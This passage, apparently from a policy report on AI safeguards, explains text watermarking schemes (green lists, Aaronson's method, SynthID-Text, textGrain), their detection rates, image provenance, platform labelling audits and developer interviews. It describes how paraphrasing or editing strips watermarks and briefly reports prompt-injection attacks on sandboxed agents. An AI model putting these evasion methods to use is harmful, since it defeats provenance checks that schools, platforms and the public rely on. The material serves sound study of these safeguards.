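Some researchers think developers should attempt such proofs for powerful AI anyway. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. The researchers compare this requirement with existing standards for critical infrastructure, and argue that systems built this way could remain competitive.

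Sceptics doubt each component. Proofs about large networks looked out of reach in 2024, and the competition results suggest that they still are. A useful model of the world would have to predict how people respond to what an AI tells them, which no science can do reliably. The specification would have to define harm. A proof based on a wrong model of the world may even make matters worse by giving regulators unwarranted confidence.

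The strongest reply is that a guarantee doesn't have to cover everything. An AI that helps run a power grid could have a specification that requires voltages and power flows to stay within engineering limits, and the 2026 competition included problems of this kind. Developers also don't have to verify the AI itself. A large model could propose a plan or write a program, and a simpler system could check it before it is used. AI-written proofs have made this much more practical than it was in 2024, because a model can now supply a program and its proof together.

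This reply works well for engineering systems with measurable limits, but it leaves out most of what people use chatbots for. The 2026 results have therefore only narrowed the disagreement. They largely answer the objection that proofs about software take too much skilled labour, but they do little to help anyone specify what harmless advice is.

Developers can still limit what an AI system is able to do. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran AI agents on the verified kernel and gave each one access only to the functions it needed, which cut the success rate of attacks through hidden instructions from 48% to 7%. The kernel can stop an agent from calling the payment function, but an agent with permission to pay can still pay a false invoice.

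Proofs about the surrounding software could also ease the lemons problem, in which customers cannot tell a careful vendor from a careless one. A customer could rerun the proof checker without trusting the vendor, and use attestation to confirm that the vendor's machines are running the version the proof covers. The customer would still need someone who could read the specification and notice what it leaves out, and few hospitals employ such a person.

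## Measurements of watermarking: quality, detection and editing

Testing text for a watermark gives only a probability, and usually only the company that holds the secret key can calculate it. A proof checker, by comparison, gives a definite answer that anyone can reproduce. Adding a watermark takes little compute and hardly affects the text, but detecting it is much harder, especially in text that is short, factual or edited.

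### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the simplest text watermarks. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to label a random part of the vocabulary "green". It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The labels change at every step, so readers can't spot the pattern by looking for overused words.

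Someone with the key can recreate the colours, count the green tokens and calculate:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step. z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT, the number of green tokens expected by chance in unmarked text.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and 130 of 200 tokens are green. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which a 16-token text reaches if every token is green.

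Real text usually has to be longer before the watermark can be detected, because often only a few next words are likely. After "The quick brown fox", the model will almost certainly continue with "jumps over the lazy dog", whether or not those words are on the watermark's green list. Favouring green words more strongly would leave more evidence, but it would also lead to worse word choices.

### Keeping the model's odds

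Later methods avoid this problem by changing only the source of the randomness. The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of a model that writes "overcast" 80% of the time and "grey" 20% of the time. With one of these watermarks, those percentages stay the same.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI, proposed the earliest method of this kind in 2022. The key and the last few tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate word, and these numbers look random to anyone without the key. The model then writes the word with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model normally gives that word.

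Suppose R is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.9 for "grey". The results are 0.5^(1/0.8), or 0.42, and 0.9^(1/0.2), or 0.59, so the model writes "grey". The exponent penalizes the less likely word just enough that, across many contexts, the model still writes "overcast" 80% of the time.

To test a text, the detector recalculates R for each word and adds up the values of −ln(1 − R), which average 1 in unmarked text. Marked text has a higher total because winning words tend to have a high R. In the example, "grey" scores 2.3.

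The drawback is that the key settles every choice. Someone who sends the same prompt twice can get exactly the same answer.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which keeps some ordinary randomness by choosing words through a tournament. The model draws several candidate words with their normal probabilities and pairs them at random. In each round, the key assigns every word a score of 0 or 1. The word with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random.

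A single round with two candidates shows why the odds stay the same:

| Scores from the key | How often this happens | Chance that "overcast" wins |
|---|---|---|
| "Overcast" 1, "grey" 0 | 25% | 96% |
| "Overcast" 0, "grey" 1 | 25% | 64% |
| Same score | 50% | 80% |

When the key gives "overcast" the higher score, "grey" can win only if both candidates are "grey", a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Averaged over all cases, "overcast" wins 80% of the time, as it would without a watermark. But the winning word scores 1 in 58% of cases, compared with 50% for unmarked text. Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds per token, and the detector averages the scores over the whole passage.

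If the model were 99% sure of "overcast", the winner would score 1 only 50.5% of the time, which gives the detector almost no signal. Researchers measure this freedom of choice as entropy. The 80–20 choice has 0.72 bits of entropy, and a 99–1 choice has 0.08.

OpenAI's textGrain sets an entropy budget, which is the share of each token's entropy that the key may control. For a token with 0.72 bits of entropy, a 50% budget means the key could determine up to 0.36 bits, and ordinary randomness would supply the rest. A larger budget makes the watermark easier to detect but the answers less varied.

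To apply the budget, textGrain uses the key to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with random numbers, one row per block. It then looks for the matching of blocks to columns that most favours high numbers while keeping the model's normal odds and staying within the budget. It picks a column and draws a token from the blocks matched to it. The detector recreates the table and checks whether the text's tokens correspond to unusually high numbers.

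According to Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, adding columns to the table can make the watermark easier to detect in heavily edited text, but a larger table requires more computation for each token. They also designed a detector whose rate of missed watermarks falls faster with text length than the rate for OpenAI's proposed detector. OpenAI could therefore improve detection somewhat without changing how it marks text.

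### Effects on quality and speed

The best evidence on quality comes from Google's live test of about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, both well within the range expected by chance. Google also had people compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side, and they showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Anthropic's internal tests also found no effect, but the company has not published the figures.

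Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that SynthID-Text makes separate answers to the same question more alike. People rating single answers could not notice this likely drawback, but someone who asks for a slogan in ten separate chats might.

The watermark also has little effect on speed. SynthID-Text increased the time per token on Gemma 7B, a small Google model, by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. Aaronson's method added 0.26%. The extra work doesn't grow with model size, so the percentage should be smaller for large chatbots.

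textGrain may be slower because it solves an optimisation problem for every token. Researchers at Meta, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), report in *TextSeal2* that this took 1–3 milliseconds in their main implementation and 0.2–0.4 in a minimal one. They had to rebuild textGrain from its description because OpenAI had not published the code, and they were comparing it with a watermark of their own.

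Production systems face a further trade-off because many use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. When the large model rejects a draft, its replacement may lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. Sander and colleagues measured the effect on answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table also gives their results for code, without speculative decoding.

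| Watermark | 200-token answers detected | The same, with speculative decoding | 256-token code answers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| textGrain, rebuilt by Meta | 89% | 67% | 46% |
| TextSeal2, from Meta | 91% | 89% | 55% |

OpenAI's method for combining textGrain with speculative decoding raised detection from 67% to 84%, but the large model then produced about 5% fewer tokens per round of checking. An engineer who had to meet a speed target might accept weaker detection to avoid that slowdown. Still, the loss is small compared with the slowdown from encryption or the accuracy lost in differentially private training. In the adoption inequality, watermarking adds little to the running part of C, and lost quality adds little to D.

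### Detection in unedited text

Detection improves with length because the signal grows faster than the noise. If the 200-token passage with 130 green tokens were twice as long and had the same share of green tokens, z would rise from 4.2 to 6.

OpenAI's tests of textGrain show the same pattern. Rijo reports that, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). Many school essays are that long, but most product reviews and social media posts are shorter.

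Text about psychology also suits a watermark, since an explanation can be phrased in many ways. OpenAI said detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics. Sander and colleagues measured this on competition mathematics problems, using speculative decoding and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even with 2,048 tokens to examine, TextSeal2 was detectable in only 41% of answers and textGrain in 38% with OpenAI's method. The other watermarks were detectable in between 7% and 22%.

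### What editing does

Changing one word in a watermarked text also damages the evidence from the next few words, because the detector uses the preceding tokens to recreate the randomness for each position. Google's experiments with SynthID-Text used the previous four tokens, so changing one token can corrupt its own score and those of the next four.

Editing can quickly weaken a watermark. Suppose a 310-token text has 65% green tokens, each list of green tokens depends on the previous four tokens, and the detector has a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector must then find at least 176 green tokens to flag the text. If someone changes 25% of the tokens at random, a token's score survives only when that token and the four before it are all unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The other tokens are green only half the time, as in unmarked text.

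| Tokens changed | Scores that survive | Expected green tokens | Approximate chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 202 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 59% | 182 | 80% |
| 25% | 24% | 166 | 15% |

OpenAI's result for textGrain is close to the last row, although its watermark works differently. Rijo reports that detection dropped to 17% after 25% of the words had changed. A student can ask another chatbot to make that many changes in seconds instead of making them by hand.

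Paraphrasing by a language model does even more damage, and it removed almost every watermark that Sander and colleagues tested. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) reports the same for diffusion language models, which need not write from left to right. After paraphrasing, detectors with a 1% false-positive rate found only 2.2–8.5% of the marked responses.

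Watermarks are harder to remove from long documents. Jonas Geiping, who helped develop the green-list watermark, told Search Engine Journal that a quick rewording is not enough to remove it, since much of the wording has to change. Watermarks are therefore most useful against people who paste long answers without changing them. They do little to stop a fraudster who expects someone to check, so for that kind of harm p₁, the probability of harm with the safeguard, stays close to p₀.

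### The 99.9% figure

These results look much worse than an earlier figure from OpenAI. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that internal OpenAI documents described the company's text watermark as 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* summarised the Journal's story.

"99.9% effective" might mean that the detector found 99.9% of marked passages, recognized 99.9% of unmarked ones as unmarked, or correctly classified 99.9% of some mixture of the two, because "effective" is not a standard measure of detection. The condition about enough new text suggests the first meaning, since length affects how many watermarks a detector finds, while a company can set the false-positive rate separately. If so, the figure probably describes long, unedited passages.

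The 2024 figure and the later ones can therefore all be accurate. In the green-token calculation, the detector finds the same watermark 99.9% of the time in an unedited text of about 230 words, and 15% of the time after a quarter of the tokens change. The 2024 watermark also probably predates textGrain. A manager who saw only the 99.9% could have concluded that the technique was ready for schools, but a teacher would also need to know the false-positive rate and how well detection works on edited essays.

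### How far to trust a positive result

The value of a positive result depends on what share of the texts are watermarked. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 written by one company's watermarked model and 900 by students. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the students' essays would flag nine of them.

| | 80% detection | 17% detection |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 80 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
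| Students' own essays flagged | 9 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Flagged essays that are AI-written | 90% | 65% |
| Unflagged essays that are AI-written | 2.2% | 8.5% |

With 80% detection, one accusation in ten would be false. If the students using AI had edited their essays enough to reduce detection to 17%, about one in three would be false. A negative result would then lower the chance that AI wrote the essay only from 10% to 8.5%. The school would mostly catch students who hadn't edited their essays.

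Real schools face a harder problem, because students use several companies' models and each watermark has its own key. A school that ran four detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would wrongly flag about 35 of the 900 honest essays. Even if the detectors caught 80% of the AI-written essays, only about 70% of the school's accusations would be right.

A common standard might avoid some of this duplication, but *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) found that researchers had hardly considered how different companies' watermarks should work together. It also found that none of the existing methods it assessed met all four criteria in the EU's AI Act.

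The company can calculate the false-positive rate in advance and lower it by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then miss more marked texts. Software that looks for an AI-like writing style can't guarantee a false-positive rate in this way, and Dathathri and colleagues note that it may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than native speakers. A watermark detector checks word choices against a secret key, so a writer's style should make little difference.

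Even a correct detection can mislead. If a student wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it, the English version would carry a full watermark because Claude chose every word, though the student supplied all the ideas. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives a similar warning about files that people have asked Claude to proofread, summarise or convert.

Few teachers can run the test themselves. Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detectors (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise…*). One technical reason for caution about releasing detectors is that anyone who has one can keep rewording a text until the detector no longer flags it.

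TextSeal2 offers a compromise by combining two keys, one of which the company can publish. At one setting, the public key alone detected 67% of 200-token answers and 27% of 100-token answers. The company keeps the other key for a stronger test that would also help it notice tampering with the public signal. Sander and colleagues did not examine other ways an attacker might exploit the public key.

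### Signed metadata and image watermarks

Content Credentials don't need a secret detector. The software that creates an image writes a note with details such as which tool made the file and when. It adds a digital fingerprint of the image, then signs the note with a private key. Anyone's software can check the signature with the matching public key and recalculate the fingerprint. If someone has altered the image or copied the note onto another image, the new fingerprint won't match the one in the note.

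A valid signature is strong evidence of which company's software signed the file, and checking it produces no statistical false positives. The signature doesn't show that a picture is truthful, since a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene.

The note's weakness is that it is separate from the picture. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* reports that uploads, file format changes, resizing and screenshots can remove or break it. People can do any of these without intending to deceive.

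An image watermark is a set of slight changes to the picture, spread out so that people don't notice them. According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*, the signal may survive some edits and can still indicate where an image came from after the metadata is gone. But the detector has to pick out a faint pattern, so false positives are possible.

Text copied from a chat window usually has no file to hold a signed note. A company could hide a pattern in lookalike characters, such as unusual spaces, which Goedecke says would take fewer resources to apply than SynthID-Text, but anyone could remove it by replacing them with ordinary characters. The watermark therefore has to be in the wording itself, which people edit far more often than they edit the pixels of an image.

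## Audits of what deployed products contain

Outsiders can test which image generators mark their output, because anyone can check an image for Content Credentials and some image watermarks have public detectors. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% and adequate deepfake labels (visible notices on realistic fake images) in 8%. The European rule requiring marking did not yet apply.

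### Fifty image generators

Rijsbosch and colleagues searched Google and Apple's App Store for "AI image generation" and took the top results, then added popular image models and apps from Hugging Face. They grouped the generators by where the underlying model came from, because the AI Act puts the marking duties on companies that offer a finished product, not on those that only develop a model.

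Ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Adobe, ran their own models. Fifteen products, such as Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, used models from other developers, usually through an API. Ten more were pages on Hugging Face where visitors can try a model, and it is unclear whether Hugging Face or the developer would be responsible for marking those images. Another fifteen were apps and websites that put their own brand on a model without naming its developer.

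The researchers generated at least two images with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student" and the other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht instead. They then inspected the metadata, ran the C2PA checking tool and two watermark detectors, and read the company's documentation and any public code.

A generator counted as watermarking its images if these checks found a machine-readable mark, including plain metadata, or if the documentation described one. A deepfake label had to be visible in the saved image, so a notice on the website did not count.

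| Source of the model | Generators tested | Mark found | Mark in some images only | Visible label always added | Visible label optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Another developer, named | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not disclosed | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Both percentages cover the same set of generators, but the watermarking figure uses a looser standard. The 38% for watermarking includes five generators that marked only some of their images, while the 8% for labels excludes five whose users could avoid the label. Excluding both groups gives 28% for watermarking and 8% for labels, and including both gives 38% and 18%. Every generator also counts equally, so ChatGPT has no more weight than an obscure phone app. The largest companies usually added a watermark, so the share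 of AI images with one may well have been higher than 38%.

The standard for "adequate" was also low. Six of the 19 generators with marks used only ordinary metadata, which anyone can delete. Excluding those six and the five inconsistent ones leaves eight generators, or 16%. However, the researchers may have missed watermarks that have no public detector and lost some metadata when saving images from sites without a download button.

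Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which develop many of the underlying models, use a free watermarking library, but many products built on their models had no watermark that the library could detect. Running costs therefore don't explain the missing watermarks well. A small app gains almost nothing from adding a watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that larger companies have more to gain because many also run search engines or social platforms and want to keep AI images out of their feeds and training data.

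Visible labels give clearer evidence about customer demand. Three generators labelled images only in their free versions, so their owners evidently expected some customers to pay for unlabelled images. Rijsbosch and colleagues also think large companies avoid visible labels because of their effect on users, not because of cost or technical difficulty. They inferred this from their results and did not interview the companies. Some large companies' generators refused to make the Trump picture, which is also a safeguard but is not included in a count of labels.

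### What happens after an upload

Most people see AI images on social media, where a mark helps only if the platform reads it and displays a label. Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open and that did not mention AI. One video can't show how often platforms fail, and Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images.

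Indicator, a news site that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, and every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Whether a file got a label depended partly on which device Indicator used to upload it, which looks more like faulty engineering than deliberate policy.

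Incompatible metadata caused some of the failures. Meta's AI tool recorded an image's origin in a metadata field defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, while OpenAI and Google used the C2PA standard. According to the IPTC, Instagram recognised some of Meta's images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

Labels are also scarce on content that other people post. Science Feedback (2026), a fact-checking organisation, found visible labels on only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation it identified across several platforms. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* examined search results on TikTok and Instagram in 2025. It found labels on about half of TikTok's AI content and 23% of Instagram's, according to Italy News' *AI slopaganda*, and none on Instagram's website. These studies cover what users see, but the researchers had to judge which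 posts were AI-generated. People who spread misinformation can also choose a generator that adds no marks, so platforms are not to blame for every missing label.

### Why an unread mark is worth little

Instagram labeled 14% of the marked images in Indicator's test. If a visible label would prevent half of the harm that a fake image causes, the mark prevents only 7% of the harm at that rate, compared with 50% if every marked image were labeled. The company that made the generator pays the same amount to add the mark in both cases, but any reduction in its own liability shrinks in proportion to the harm prevented. It also can't easily advertise the mark, because few people will ever see a label.

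Platforms gain little from detecting marks if few generators add them, which gives them a reason to wait. But that can't explain why Google and Meta regularly failed to label images from their own AI tools in October 2025, since each controlled both the generator and the platform. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Poor coordination between teams at each company is another plausible reason, though outsiders couldn't confirm it.

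Marks that platforms don't display still have some uses, though these don't help the person looking at the picture. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, said that many platforms read C2PA data and sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. A company can also use its own watermark to filter AI images out of its training data.

### Scores for promises

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Apple, made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. One commitment was to develop "robust" watermarking or provenance systems for AI-generated audio and images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no criteria based on the commitments, using what the company had published by the end of 2024.

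Four criteria covered watermarking: a system for audio, a system for images, a tool to recognise the company's own content, and work on industry standards. The average score on these was 92%, compared with 53% across all the criteria, but companies without audio or image models got full marks by default. The eight companies with such models averaged about 84%. Six of them scored 100%, Stability AI scored 75% because it had no qualifying system for audio, and Apple scored zero.

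Companies earned these scores by describing a safeguard, whether or not it worked. Meta scored 100%, but in March 2026 Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai website, and Instagram had the worst labelling record of the five platforms. The commitment also didn't cover text, so OpenAI could get full marks without releasing its text watermark.

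The privacy score is even weaker evidence about products. The companies had promised to work on "advancing privacy", and ten of the 16 earned the point. Amazon earned it for publishing research, including work on private text generation. A company could therefore keep this promise without putting differential privacy or secure computation in anything it sold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the wording was too vague to judge consistently. Before discussion, their two scorers agreed on 76% of all scores.

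In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared watermarking at seven companies. Only Google DeepMind had a text watermark in use. OpenAI had one that it had not shipped, and the institute found none at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI. It found image marks at Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but none at xAI, although Rijsbosch and colleagues had found metadata in xAI's images that year. Either the product changed between the two checks or the institute missed a mark it could have found by inspecting the files.

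The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) praised Google DeepMind for "strong watermark protection". But its panel of seven experts gave each company a single grade for nine indicators, including watermarking, user privacy and military use. The grades, a C for Google DeepMind and a B− for Anthropic, are therefore a poor guide to which company had the better watermark.

### Audits since August 2026

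New European and Californian rules took effect on August 2, 2026, and California's require large AI providers to offer public detectors. Ten days later, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS published the results of their check of 13 companies, most of which make images, video or audio. Seven had no dedicated public detector. In 243 tests, only one company's detector recognised all the images from that company's own generator.

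Ten days is a short time, and more detectors may have appeared since. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, lists Meta and TikTok among the companies that introduced detectors in the months around the deadline. The August audit also tested something different from the earlier ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues had looked for marks in images, and a generator can mark every image without giving the public any way to check. Comparing the two audits therefore can't show how much marking increased after the rules took effect.

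The results for advertisements are worse. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files as containing AI-generated media, of which only two disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). The company has an interest in finding undisclosed AI, and its detector will have made mistakes. Even if half of its flags were wrong, though, the disclosure rate would be only about 0.1%. A disclosure may be missing because the generator never made one, or because an advertiser or platform removed it.

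Platforms have also changed their policies since these audits. In December 2026, Instagram gave creators more of the responsibility for labelling, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). Facebook plans to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). Facebook needs some way to recognise that content, so its policy could make the marks that generators add more valuable.

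### What outside audits miss

Auditors often depend on tools that the audited companies control. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) noticed that Google's Gemini gave wrong answers about SynthID watermarks when someone uploaded several files in one chat. Gemini appeared to repeat its result for the first file for all the others. Google fixed the fault after Lead Stories reported it, but anyone who had already counted watermarked images this way would have got the wrong total. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that the European rule doesn't require independent audits or a shared test, and lets companies control the detectors.

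A watermark leaves a signal that auditors can try to detect, but they have no comparable test for differential privacy. Failing to extract memorised text from a chatbot would not show that the developer had used it, because ordinary models also resist most attempts. Outsiders have to rely on what companies disclose, for example in a registry of differential privacy deployments. They also cannot tell whether a company has verified its software unless it shares the proofs, and attestations likewise help only if the company makes them available.

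Audits therefore cover watermarking far more than the other safeguards. Both the White House scoring and the *AI Safety Index* have criteria for it, but neither has one specifically for differential privacy, secure computation or formal verification. Watermarking gets more coverage because it is the easiest to look for, so these audits don't show that companies neglect it the most.

An audit cannot establish why an app's files lack Content Credentials. The developer may have rejected them because customers objected, lost them when compressing the files, or never heard of them.

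## Interviews with the people who build AI products

Five interview studies published between 2023 and 2025 asked a total of 114 people who build AI products about why safeguards are missing. The studies dealt mainly with privacy and attacks on models, so they are far more informative about differential privacy and secure computation than about watermarks or formal verification.

Most of the counts below come from open conversations. If 7 of 35 people mentioned a problem, the other 28 may have had it too without bringing it up.

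### Knowing about a technique and using it

Klymenko and colleagues asked their 25 European developers to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency, and got 23 different orderings. Twenty-five random rankings would also produce about 23 on average, since five items can be ordered in 120 ways. Seven developers ranked memorisation and leakage first, and six ranked it last.

Some of this disagreement may come from the question, which didn't specify whether the risk was to users, developers or businesses. People also used different criteria, with some giving priority to risks that cause other risks and others to whatever had recently gone wrong. One developer put data management last because companies already know how to do it. Still, a team that disagrees about which risk is most urgent will find it hard to choose which safeguard to pay for.

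The interviewers then asked which protections the developers knew, showed them a list of 19 and invited comments. The developers also filled in a questionnaire on whether they had heard of, considered or used each one. They knew most of the protections, but reported using little beyond basic methods such as anonymisation.

| Technique | Developers who commented | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
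| Differential privacy | 9 | Strong reputation, open-source tools | Privacy is hard to measure, results lose accuracy, some data is noisy already |
| Homomorphic encryption | 7 | Almost nothing | Unclear how it applies to AI models, slow, expensive, not standardised |
| Trusted execution environments | 3 | Almost nothing | Doubts about cost, depends on the company's infrastructure |
| Secret sharing (the basis of much multiparty computation) | 1 | Almost nothing | Many did not recognise the term |
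| Federated learning (training a shared model without pooling the data) | 9 | Helps with European rules on medical data | Hard to define which attacks it should stop |
| Synthetic data (artificial records modelled on real ones) | 15 | Widely used, helpful with medical data | No provable guarantee, can leak traits of the original data |
| Cleaning personal details out of data | 11 | Seven called it essential | Harder than it seems, especially in unstructured text |

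Developers' complaints about homomorphic encryption match its measured speed, but their doubts about the cost of trusted execution environments look outdated. They preferred data cleaning and synthetic data, which are easy to apply but come with no mathematical guarantee. Many gave no direct answer when asked which techniques worked least well, so some may have recognised the names without knowing much about how the techniques work.

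Low use of safeguards is sometimes due to developers' lack of control over the model rather than neglect. Eleven of the 25 interviewees worked on adding AI features to other products. A developer who uses someone else's model through an API can't decide to train it with differential privacy.

Some developers thought the remaining obstacles had little to do with technology. A privacy engineer said adopting these techniques was "just a matter of effort". Another engineer thought companies could use differential privacy to deal with memorisation if they weren't rushing to release models.

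In an earlier study, *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good* (2024), Lee, Gao and colleagues found less awareness when they interviewed 35 people from 25 companies about their privacy work on consumer AI products. Participants worried about leaks and about data that could identify someone, but did not bring up attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. Everyone in the study had taken part in discussions about users' privacy, so the average developer probably knew even less. The difference may not mean that awareness grew, because Lee and colleagues also interviewed designers and product managers, while all of Klymenko's participants were technical.

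### Why people do the work, and why they don't

Lee and colleagues asked 35 people what had motivated them to work on privacy. Nineteen mentioned laws or company policies, nine mentioned business reasons such as clients' concerns, and five wanted to build responsible products.

Nineteen also said privacy added engineering work, such as more complicated data pipelines and long waits for reviews. Nine put features and user experience first, and seven described a loss in model performance. These answers correspond to the terms for cost and lost customers in the adoption inequality.

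Building a safeguard can hurt an employee's career even when the safeguard would be profitable for the company. Seven people described this kind of disadvantage, which the inequality leaves out because it affects the employee. A technical lead said that people who handled privacy properly completed less work and were promoted more slowly than their peers. An engineer said that his team was always rewarded for delivering quickly, so privacy became an afterthought.

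Security work has similar problems. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) examines defences against adversarial attacks, in which someone uses crafted inputs or tampered training data to make a model fail or leak information. These defences include differentially private training and proofs of robustness. The researchers hired 21 data scientists and engineers through Upwork, a freelancing website, for 90-minute interviews. The job advert didn't mention security, so it wouldn't have attracted people with a special interest in it.

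Nearly half of the interviewees did not know about adversarial attacks, and only one had implemented a defence. Several thought that security had nothing to do with machine learning. One believed that attackers would first have to break into the company's internal systems, even though they could have attacked its models through the API it offered to outsiders. Someone who makes this mistake will underestimate the probability of harm, and therefore the value of the safeguard.

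People who did see a need for defences had trouble finding usable ones. One had to read academic papers three or four times to follow them. Several said they would look for a ready-made defence in the software they already used, but none knew of one. Mink and colleagues write, however, that tools were readily available. Others had no time in their projects, or had clients who would not accept lower accuracy. One analyst said that a bank would lose money if its model became less accurate, so the security staff would have to adapt.

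Two earlier studies of machine learning security had similar findings. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* and found that most lacked the means to protect their models or respond to attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This suggests that companies respond to risks they have noticed, although the survey can't show whether they noticed the risks before adding the defences.

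More recent evidence is much weaker. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. People with a security background were more concerned about attacks, while a machine learning background made no statistically significant difference. But ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, leaving only two people for comparison, and the result for work experience narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold, with a p-value of 0.056.

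### When experts hesitate

Lack of knowledge can't explain why specialists hold back. For *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) built a prototype of a public register where organisations could record how they use differential privacy. A full entry gives the value of ε, what counts as one unit of protection, who can see the raw data and the reasons for each choice. The researchers entered 21 real deployments from published papers and blog posts, ten of them at the most detailed level, then watched 16 practitioners use the register. All 16 had made or evaluated a real deployment, and 14 had doctorates.

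Six of the 16 practitioners saw risks in publishing such details. One feared that regulators could use them against a company. Another said that an entry would reveal that the company was using sensitive data, and a third expected colleagues to see it as a liability. So some practitioners do fear that advertising a safeguard creates a legal burden. However, they worried about publishing the details, and a company can avoid that risk by using differential privacy without telling anyone.

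Some companies may be using differential privacy without reporting it. One participant knew of large companies that had trained models with it, but noticed few machine learning projects in the register, and suspected that these companies weren't confident enough in the protection to report it. Steed and Acquisti (2024), in *Algorithmic Decoupling and the Adoption of `Privacy-Preserving' Analytics*, write that use of such techniques is growing in industry and government, but that their effect on privacy is still unclear.

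Participants also expected adding entries to take time and effort. One said people had better things to do, though two others said they would add their own deployments.

Experts, at least, also seem to assume the worst of a company that discloses little. Participants tended to rate sparsely documented deployments as worse, even though the researchers had told them that the level of detail was not a measure of quality. Five participants wanted to use the register to persuade colleagues, especially lawyers and managers, who like to see that other organisations have done the same thing, so each company that hides its deployment makes it harder for others to get theirs approved.

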